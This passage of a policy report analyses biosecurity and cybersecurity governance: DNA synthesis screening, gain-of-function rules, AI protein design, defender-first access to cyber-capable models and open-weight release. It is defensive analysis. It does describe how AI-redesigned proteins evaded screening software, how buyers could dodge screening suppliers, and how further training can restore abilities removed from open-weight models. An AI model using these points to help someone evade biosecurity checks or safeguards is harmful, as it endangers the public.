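Nobody knows how much of the risk comes from insiders. If the FBI was right, an insider carried out the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, while the biological attacks by the Aum Shinrikyo cult, whose members were outsiders, infected nobody. Two cases are far too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that insiders deserve attention out of proportion to their numbers.

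The risk per person can also change. A panel led by a psychiatrist concluded in 2011 that information in Ivins's records should have kept him from getting access, so better vetting might have removed the danger without closing a laboratory. The number of registered organisations has fallen, from about 400 in 2008 to fewer than 250 by the early 2020s. It seems that defensive research does create more insiders, and that this is a reason to limit and vet access to the most dangerous material rather than to stop the research.

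Laboratories can also spread material by accident. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people downwind, and officials blamed contaminated meat. In 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax that it believed was dead. Nearly 200 laboratories had received it.

### Oversight of pathogen research

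The simplest way for a government to avoid the unilateralist's curse is to review risky experiments before anyone performs them, while there is no result to leak or publish. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Three years later it replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

An executive order of May 2025 required stricter rules, and the resulting policy, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the term covers work on a biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment.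 Institutions must check all their life-science research against this definition. Doubtful projects can receive funding only after further review, including by an independent body.

Earlier American rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, which are easy to apply but leave out dangerous experiments on unlisted microbes. The new definition covers those experiments, but it creates much more paperwork and leaves more room for disagreement about what counts as a substantial risk. A cautious university might drop useful vaccine research rather than risk losing federal money for up to five years.

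The policy also works mainly through funding. It requires institutions to monitor some research that the government doesn't fund, but it has little power over laboratories abroad or private companies without federal grants. The most optimistic researchers may well go there.

### How DNA screening works

Since researchers can build some viruses from ordered DNA, guarding existing samples is no longer enough. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the order and the customer:

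1. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. The company confirms who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order.
3. If the software flags a sequence, a specialist reviews it and may ask the customer to explain.
4. The company fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

Checking the ordered sequence or the customer's identity is not enough alone. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and a customer with false credentials may pass an identity check. Screening protects best against opportunistic adversaries and does little against insiders, who may not need to order DNA.

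*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a charitable foundation. The foundation wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily, and enough uncertainty about individual suppliers that an attacker cannot easily find a lax one.

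Screening works better when buyers do not know which suppliers do it. If 80% of suppliers screened, and 90% of those recognised a given dangerous sequence, a buyer who chose at random would set off an alarm 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen could always avoid it. Reporting helps too, because someone who tried three suppliers at random might get the DNA from one of them but would have a 98% chance of alerting at least one.

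### Proteins redesigned by AI

AI can now rewrite a protein's sequence so that screening software may not recognise it, while keeping the protein's shape and perhaps its function. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They used openly available AI tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. When they ran the variants through four screening programs, thousands passed undetected.

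Software makers then repaired their programs. In a second test, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous variants, the trade publication GlobalSpec reported. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked, and the danger may have been smaller than the first result suggested. The repair could also become outdated as design tools improve. A scientist commenting for Britain's Science Media Centre said that predicting which entirely new proteins could be harmful would be harder.

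The team handled its information very differently from the H5N1 researchers. It had its first results in October 2023, two years before publication. When the team showed the results to Greg McKelvey, then in charge of biosecurity at the National Security Council, he advised against distributing them, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT. The team worked privately with screening companies, which released their fixes before the paper came out. An independent biosecurity organisation still holds some of the data and methods and decides who may see them.

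Biosecurity officials had wanted a system like that in 2012. It suited this case unusually well because a few software makers could fix the weakness, whereas no comparable fix existed for a flu virus that could spread through the air.

### The rules in late 2026

American nucleic acid screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010, and in April 2024 the White House issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal research funding. An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) says this left the future of screening uncertain. The replacement was issued on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

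Under the new U.S. policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, certification involves testing of the screening software by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suppliers must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs authorised by approved software, except for limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

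The main weakness is that private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding can still buy from anyone. The policy also doesn't cover machines that laboratories already own, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised this problem in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

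Only Congress can easily extend the rules to everyone. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined biologists, security experts and DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening. The letter, which Ossoff (2026) quoted to the White House science office, warned that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons could "meaningfully erode". Industries don't usually ask to be regulated, but responsible DNA companies have a commercial reason to do so, because they pay for screening while competitors who skip it can charge less.

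Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January that would require all suppliers to screen orders and customers, and a House bill followed on 31 August. Neither had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who must screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded researchers |
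| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024, apparently still voluntary | Nobody by law |
| European Union | Biotech Act proposed in December 2025, not yet adopted | Nobody yet under EU-wide law |

The EU proposal would require suppliers to screen orders and customers across the single market. Full negotiations between the EU institutions had not yet begun in mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. The EU's member governments agreed a position on biotechnology that June, but it concerned a separate directive on modified microbes and organ processing (National Law Review, *Council of the EU Agrees on Mandate on Measures to Advance Biotechnology*, 2026).

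American rules may still affect suppliers elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that even without an international agreement, foreign companies may adopt screening to sell to American customers. This is plausible for large suppliers that want to sell to American universities, but much less likely for a small company that sells only in its own country.

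### Biological design tools

The AI tools that can challenge screening software are also valuable in medicine. A biological design tool is an AI model that learns mainly from biological data, such as protein sequences, rather than from ordinary text. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) gives the example of esmGFP, a fluorescent protein designed by AI. Its sequence is very different from any known natural one, yet it glowed when researchers made it. In August 2026 scientists from Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published the AI-designed genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria and could help treat disease.

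Most such tools are easy to get, and they have almost certainly already spread widely. In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified more than 1,100 AI tools for biology and assessed 57 of the most advanced. They put 13 in their highest category of concern, and eight of the 13 were fully open. These ratings are expert judgements about what someone might do with a tool, not evidence that anyone has used one to cause harm. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, cited a survey of 375 tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

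Some developers leave dangerous data out of training. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. James Black and colleagues reported in 2025 that further training could restore some of the missing ability, a weakness this safeguard shares with others on open-weight models.

An alternative is managed access, a form of hosted access in which developers admit users according to who they are and what they need. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has proposed a framework for this. Such a system could let a university laboratory use a tool that an anonymous visitor could not. It would also burden researchers at small institutions and in poorer countries, who may find it harder to prove that they are legitimate.

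Substitutes can quickly undo limits on access to a design tool. In May 2024 Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but offered it only through a website with limits on use, seemingly for largely commercial reasons. More than a thousand scientists and others signed a protest because they could not check or build on the work. DeepMind released the code six months later and made the weights available to academics on request, but by the end of the year other groups had published open models of similar ability.

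Restrictions on biological data may last longer than restrictions on models. In 2026 a group including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed tiers of protection for such data, with the tightest limits on a small amount of new data that would most help a model predict dangerous traits. A rival's published model could replace a restricted one, but replacing restricted data would require new laboratory work, which is slow, expensive and possible to oversee. The proposal cannot withdraw data that is already public, and a state could still run the experiments in secret.

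Governments could also require developers to report their most powerful biological models. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 required this for models trained with more than 10²³ operations, mainly on biological sequences. That threshold was a thousandth of the one for general models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Can chatbots make a novice into a virologist?

General AI models raise a different concern, because they might give laboratory skills to people who have none. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment on this question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI models. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI,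 Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, with safety training but no scientific instruction. Working with a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

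The models seemed to help a little with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the results were in, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

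The trial had only nine successes on its main measure, too few to rule out an important effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would probably have missed the effect more than half the time. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into capable virologists in eight weeks. It is weak evidence about rare, highly motivated people and provides no evidence about trained biologists or organised teams.

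The trial also cannot show how much later models would help, which depends on why the AI group struggled. If the main barrier was tacit knowledge, such as steady hands and a feel for when cells look healthy, better written advice might not help much. But RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio studied the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's summary. Hong and colleagues also found that the models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials in one of the tasks. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so this part of the barrier could fall quickly. No comparable public trial seems to have tested models from 2026.

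Automated laboratories might also reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. In 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to one and had it test more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein. Hindustan Times reported that the cost of the ingredients fell from $698 to $422 per gram of protein, but people still had to keep the laboratory running. Such laboratories are expensive and belong to companies that can check their customers and refuse jobs, as DNA suppliers can.

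## Giving defenders access first

Before publishing their findings, Microsoft's protein researchers gave the makers of DNA-screening software time to fix it. The practice comes from software security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the program's maker privately and waits for a patch before telling the public. AI developers now apply the same idea to whole models. In a defender-first window, selected defenders can use a model for some months before anyone else.

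### A secret with a deadline

A software maker may be slow to fix a flaw because its customers bear most of the harm if someone exploits it. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled this problem in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a body acting in the public interest decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the maker decides when to release a patch. The maker usually takes longer than is best for society, but the body can hurry it by shortening the secret period. The best deadline balances this pressure against the risk that attackers learn of the flaw before a patch exists.

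A longer period before publication doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the faulty feature, the public body has more power over the maker and can publish sooner. Earlier publication can leave users who have no workaround worse off.

People who find a software vulnerability now usually wait 90 days before publishing it. Under the convention that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes, they publish about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, which gives users time to install the patch.

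Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until attackers find it independently. After that, secrecy only keeps users uninformed. At a rediscovery rate of 15% a year, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within 90 days is about 4%. If AI cut the average wait for rediscovery to three months, the chance would be 63%.

Even a patch can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), turning a patch into an exploit used to take days or weeks and can now take hours.

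Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds that disclosing flaws can be the best policy only when attackers need few resources to search for unknown flaws. If searching takes many resources, disclosure may reveal a flaw they would never have found. Because AI reduces the resources needed, Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's remaining advantage is having a better model than the attacker.

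### A race with unequal steps

They studied that advantage as a game with three players. An AI developer decides when a defender and an attacker each get a new model. The two then race in one-week rounds to patch or exploit the same software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, and can also work backwards from the patch once it is out.

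Each step has a fixed chance of success per week, κ, which depends on the model the player is using. A step takes 1/κ weeks on average, so a series of steps takes

1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + …

With Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker has an estimated 31% chance per week of finding a flaw, then a 26% chance per week of building an exploit. The two steps take about seven weeks on average. The defender has the same chance of finding the flaw, then a 31% chance per week of writing a patch and a 37% chance per week of testing it successfully. Including a week to ship the patch, these steps take about ten weeks, and users need nine more to install it everywhere.

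The table applies this calculation to other models. It covers a single flaw and ignores exploits that attackers build from patches.

| Models in use | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both sides have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

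When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's total losses hardly changed, presumably because patches also arrived sooner. When only the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker stayed one model behind, the frequency fell to 0.26 in the general comparison. In a more detailed case with two flaws, giving the defender access first for a limited window reduced it from 0.34 to 0.27. The developer did best in that case when the window lasted 24 rounds, or 168 days. With one flaw, the best window was half as long.

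Landolt and colleagues attribute the rise in attacks to the defender having more steps to complete. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because the table's first row shows that the defender has the same number of steps with GPT-4o and still ships first on average. The attacker overtakes the defender because its estimated weekly chance of building an exploit rises more than sixfold between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, while the defender's chance of testing a patch successfully only triples. If defensive skills had improved as fast, giving both sides the new model might have looked much less harmful.

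These estimates are the weakest part of the work because they came from a language model. The researchers had GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate weekly chances of success from published test results. Nobody measured how often real security teams or attackers complete these steps. When the researchers varied the estimates according to how much the simulated experts disagreed, a defender-first window was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials. But five roles played by one model probably share the same errors, so their disagreement likely understates the real uncertainty.

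The length of the window is even less certain because it depends on what each week of delay costs the developer, which is not public. The researchers chose a cost at which a window of intermediate length is best. A developer with much higher costs would release the model to everyone at once. The figure of 168 days is therefore an example result from their calculation and a poor guide to how long a real window should last.

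In the game, attacks and losses depended most on how quickly the defender could write and test patches. A developer that wants its early access program to protect people should therefore help defenders fix flaws as well as find them.

### Will protection arrive in time?

The attacker in this game cannot get the new model until the developer releases it. A real attacker might steal it, or find an adequate substitute, while the window is still open. Commey allows for this. A window gives selected defenders an exclusive head start only if they have protection in place before sophisticated adversaries get an equivalent capability and before the public release. The chance of this is

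P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

- μ is the rate at which the selected defenders put protection in place, so their average wait is 1/μ years.
- λ is the rate at which sophisticated adversaries get an adequate substitute, with an average wait of 1/λ years.
- τ is the length of the window in years.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The fraction is the chance that defenders would win the race if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

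With μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, defenders need about five months on average and adversaries about thirteen. A one-year window then works about 70% of the time (0.725 × 0.968). With μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, defenders need two years on average and adversaries only three months, and the same window works about 11% of the time. Making the window permanent would hardly help, because the chance of success cannot exceed μ/(μ + λ), which is 0.111 in this case.

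| Case | μ | λ | τ | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70% |
| Window twice as long | 2.5 | 0.95 | 2 years | 72% |
| Defenders twice as fast | 5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 84% |
| Adversaries need five months on average | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1 year | 51% |
| Slow defenders, fast adversaries | 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |

Doubling the window adds two percentage points to the starting case, while doubling the defenders' speed adds almost fourteen. The fourth row uses a five-month wait because the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. At that pace, a year of exclusive access would give defenders a head start only about half the time.

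These rates are illustrative. The formula also assumes that the defenders are a single organisation, that their repairs work, and that their copy of the model never leaks. It gives the chance that protection arrives first, but doesn't measure how many people are protected.

Commey recommends tying the window to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to the calendar alone. This would stop a developer from counting a year of unused access as a year of protection. But a window that stayed open until the work was finished would have no deadline, and in Arora, Telang and Xu's model the deadline is what makes a slow software maker hurry. A sensible arrangement would probably set both milestones and a final date.

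### Making defenders pay for breaches

The law could also push defenders to use the early-access period well by making them liable for the harm when someone breaks in. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, and the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. In the model, early access lets the bank remove flaws before the attacker can start searching, and liability determines how hard the bank works to remove them.

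It can be better to make the bank pay for only part of the harm from a breach, because an attacker who expects flaws to disappear has a reason to hurry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected harm to society from a breach is 40, and that greater liability makes the bank spend 10 more on finding and repairing flaws. If the attacker carried on as before, the expected harm would fall to 25 and the spending would be worthwhile. If the attacker searches faster in response, the harm may fall only to 33, so society would spend 10 to save 7.

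A longer window strengthens the case for liability, because the bank can respond to the incentive before the attacker gets access. In the main case Gans considers, full liability is best if the window is long enough. But a long window also makes everyone else wait for a useful model, and when they lose a lot by waiting, a shorter window with partial liability can be better.

Gans also finds that when AI improves both sides' searching equally, staged access becomes the best choice in more situations, but the best delay is not necessarily longer. A developer therefore can't assume that each stronger model needs a longer delay than the last.

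These results apply when the bank starts with little exposure to attack and can repair its own software. Much of the world's important software is in a worse position. It may contain many serious flaws, and volunteers maintain some of it. Making those volunteers liable might lead them to stop maintaining it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began the best-documented attempt to give defenders access first in early April 2026. It offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model to the public. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million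 in credits for using the model. It reasoned that abilities like the model's would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

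Anthropic published these totals itself and had a commercial interest in high numbers. The best check on them comes from its separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Mythos Preview reported 6,202 serious flaws in those projects. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious.

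Repairing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws to the code's maintainers, and it knew of patches for only 75, or 14%. It was still early in the 90-day period, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. But several said they were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Organisations that could change their own code did far better. Companies using Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells to businesses, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general sale. This count is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because it includes flaws of every severity. Even so, the difference suggests that a slightly weaker model can do more good than a stronger one if only the weaker model's users are able to make repairs.

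This experience supports Landolt and colleagues' finding that patching is the most important step, but it casts doubt on their estimates. Their panel rated finding a flaw as slightly harder for Mythos Preview than testing a patch, whereas in practice finding flaws had become by far the easier task.

The slow repairs also made Anthropic's list of flaws worth stealing. Anthropic had reported 455 flaws that still had no known patch, and it was preparing to report another 827 that reviewers had confirmed or the model had rated as serious. A thief who copied the list would have had nearly 1,300 leads on ways into widely used software, without needing the model. A developer that finds flaws faster than others can repair them has to guard its list of flaws as carefully as its model's weights.

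The window seems to have been fairly short. An American developer reported that Z.AI's open-weight model had come close to Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits by September 2026. If that is right, defenders had about five months before anyone could download a similar ability. This happens to be close to the 168 days in the game, although the developer chooses when to end the window there, whereas a competitor ended this one.

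### Restricting functions instead of customers

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, widely releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. On 1 September 2026, it classed Astra as its first model to reach the critical level for cyber risk under its safety rules, and it began the release two days later. Only a small group of testers was to get Astra's full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to widen access later through a programme called Daybreak.

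This approach spares most customers from waiting for a model they want for other work. But it depends on filters recognising dangerous requests, which they often cannot do from the wording alone, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for judging the user as well as the request.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program removes some safeguards on its public models for security professionals with a legitimate purpose. But the victim of an attack may have only hours to respond, which is too little time to apply for access. For such emergencies, Commey suggests that providers approve responders in advance. A responder could then unlock a hosted model for one case, in an isolated workspace, with records that nobody can alter undetected and a review afterwards.

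### Who counts as a defender, and who decides

Researchers call the general strategy differential access. It means giving defenders more of a capability than attackers can get, with tighter limits as the capability becomes more dangerous. To choose among defenders, a developer can ask how many other people depend on each one, and whether that defender could use the model well and keep it secure. A large cloud company does well on both counts. A rural hospital may be just as important to its patients but have nobody to run the model or act on the results.

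Glasswing's first partners were mostly makers of widely used software, and all the named launch partners had their headquarters in the United States. There is good reason to start with software makers, since a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it, including people who never had access to the model. But it doesn't protect software that a hospital, a small company or a foreign government wrote for itself, and those organisations still have to install the repairs that others make. A trusted security company could help a hospital more directly by testing the hospital's systems with the model and sharing the results, without the hospital needing access.

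Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, provided they met its requirements. Wider access protects more software but also creates more ways for outsiders to reach the model. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. This would do less harm than theft of the model's weights, because Anthropic could close the account once it noticed.

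Identity checks would not stop every approved user from misusing the model. Peter Williams, who sold exploits from his employer, Trenchant, to a Russian broker, would have passed almost any identity check, and Trenchant served governments that considered themselves defenders. Records of what each user does with the model are probably more informative, although a company may not want an AI developer to see every weakness in its systems.

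Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners itself, though it consulted the US government and others before the June expansion. A developer knows its model best and can act quickly, but its interests differ from the public's. Landolt and colleagues note that a developer weighs what it would lose by delaying release, so it may give defenders a shorter period of early access than would be best for society. It may also favour large customers or investors. Amazon and Google, two of the launch partners, were major investors in Anthropic. They were also obvious choices on security grounds, so it would be hard for an outsider to tell whether favouritism played a part.

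An independent body could decide who qualifies for early access instead, as one does for the restricted data from Microsoft's protein study. It would have to work much faster than such bodies usually do, since taking a few months could use up most of the defenders' head start.

Governments are the hardest participants to hold to defensive use. Anthropic said in May that it would work with the United States and its allies to bring in more partners. A government agency may use early access to repair public systems, or it may keep the flaws it finds for spying, as the NSA did for years with the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. A developer could require every participant to report flaws promptly to the software's maker. If the developer hosted the model, it could check those reports against what the model had found, but an intelligence agency would probably insist on running the model where the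 developer could not see the results.

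## Comparing restriction, open release and not building

A defender-first window normally ends with public release. Some people favor releasing a capability at once, others favor restricting it indefinitely, and a few capabilities look so dangerous that scientists have urged everyone not to create them. The choice depends largely on who could get the capability anyway and whether anyone could undo the harm.

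### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, assess open-weight AI by its marginal risk: how much a release increases harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. If H₁ is the expected harm with the release and H₀ the expected harm without it, the marginal risk is

H₁ − H₀

A model that only repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds almost nothing to the risk, even if its answers look alarming. For a similar reason, the European Union's code of practice waives security commitments for models no more capable than one already available for download.

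Kapoor and colleagues propose that researchers measure marginal risk by identifying the threat and the likely attackers, describing the existing risk and defences, and then looking for evidence that the model adds to the risk. They also ask researchers to assess how easily new defences could counter any added risk, and to state their assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked left out part of this analysis.

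Their own preliminary results varied widely by threat. They judged the marginal risk of open-weight models low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could tailor open-weight image models to a particular victim and run them on a phone or laptop, and the available defences were weak.

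The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and needs to be redone because AI models have since become far better at finding and exploiting flaws. It also rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. Even a good comparison made on release day can become outdated if users later train the model further and weaken its safeguards.

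Judging each release separately can also hide a large combined increase in harm. If ten successive models each raised expected harm by 2%, no single release would look important, but together they would raise it by 22%. A release can look harmless because a similar model is already available, but that model may be available only because another developer made the same argument.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of release, the downsides of withholding it and any danger nobody has thought of.

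### Who is delayed?

Commey weighs benefits as well as harms, and begins by asking whom a restriction delays. In the model's baseline, sophisticated adversaries obtain an adequate substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, so they wait about 13 months on average. Defenders without special access obtain one at a rate of 0.70 and wait about 17 months. Releasing the model adds nothing for someone who would have had an equivalent by then anyway. After t years, the expected capability that release adds for an actor is therefore

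q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the full capability is to that actor, and λ is the actor's rate of finding a substitute. The table applies the formula to the baseline rates after one year, assuming the capability is equally useful to everyone (q = 1).

| Actor | Chance of having a substitute without release | What release adds, as a share of the full capability |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
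| Defenders without special access | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic adversaries with no other route | Close to zero | Nearly 1 |

In this case restriction holds back ordinary defenders more than the states and large criminal groups it may be aimed at, but it holds back opportunists most of all. The comparison between defenders and these sophisticated adversaries is fragile. If the capability were more than 28% more useful to the adversaries than to defenders, the adversaries would gain more from release.

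These gains still have to be converted into harm done and harm prevented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders with the full capability would prevent 100 units of harm, while sophisticated adversaries with it would cause 60 and opportunists 20. After a year, release would have prevented 49.7 units and caused 43.2. It would be worthwhile only if losing the power to recall the model did less than 6.5 units of harm. If there were twice as many opportunists, release would do more harm than good even if losing that power did none.

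Commey's full model compares four policies and adds benefits such as privacy and competition. In the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years did best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Because this is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, it doesn't indicate how long a real window should be.

Commey then varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 settings and recorded which policy did best in each.

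| Policy | Share of settings in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

The settings cover ranges that Commey chose, and nobody has shown that the real values are equally likely to fall anywhere within them, so these shares are not the probabilities that each policy is right. With narrower ranges, controlled access did best in only 7.7% of settings. With wider ones it did best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

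Opportunistic misuse affected the result more than the speed at which sophisticated adversaries found substitutes. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. It did best in 25.3% of settings in the quarter where adversaries found substitutes most slowly, and still did best in 12.9% in the quarter where they found them fastest. When many opportunists are waiting, release isn't justified just because hostile states will soon have the capability anyway, an argument that advocates of release often make.

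### The case for restriction

Restriction is most attractive when a mistake would be permanent, because a developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to release it. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that when capable models run on local hardware, outsiders can no longer detect misuse or enforce safeguards. The argument concerns terrorists and other non-state groups seeking weapons of mass destruction.

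Waiting can be worthwhile even when release looks beneficial on average. Suppose a model would bring benefits of 100 but has a 10% chance of also enabling harm of 500. Releasing it now has an expected value of 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50. If waiting a year would reduce the benefits to 80 but reveal whether the model was dangerous, the developer could release it only if it was safe. Waiting would then have an expected value of 0.9 × 80 = 72.

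The advantage of waiting is 22 in this example, but it falls to 11 if there is a 50% chance that a rival immediately releases an equivalent model. If the rival is certain to do so, the advantage disappears. Restriction therefore works best when a developer is well ahead, or when all the developers who could release a similar model agree to wait. Without an agreement, the developer most optimistic about release will probably decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

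Restriction also concentrates power. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may be used for, and that businesses relying on the same model can all fail at once. They compare this second risk to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks disclosed in 2018 that exploited weaknesses in processors used by much of the world.

A developer's preference for restricting or releasing a model is poor evidence of what is best for society, because the developer has its own interests at stake. Commey notes that restriction brings a company subscription revenue and keeps its customers dependent whether or not it makes anyone safer, so the company may restrict a model more than the public interest requires. A company may also release a model too freely to weaken a competitor or win users, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

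### The case for release and resilience

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that future AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks. But she doubts that governments can restrict a given ability indefinitely, because it soon becomes cheap to copy.

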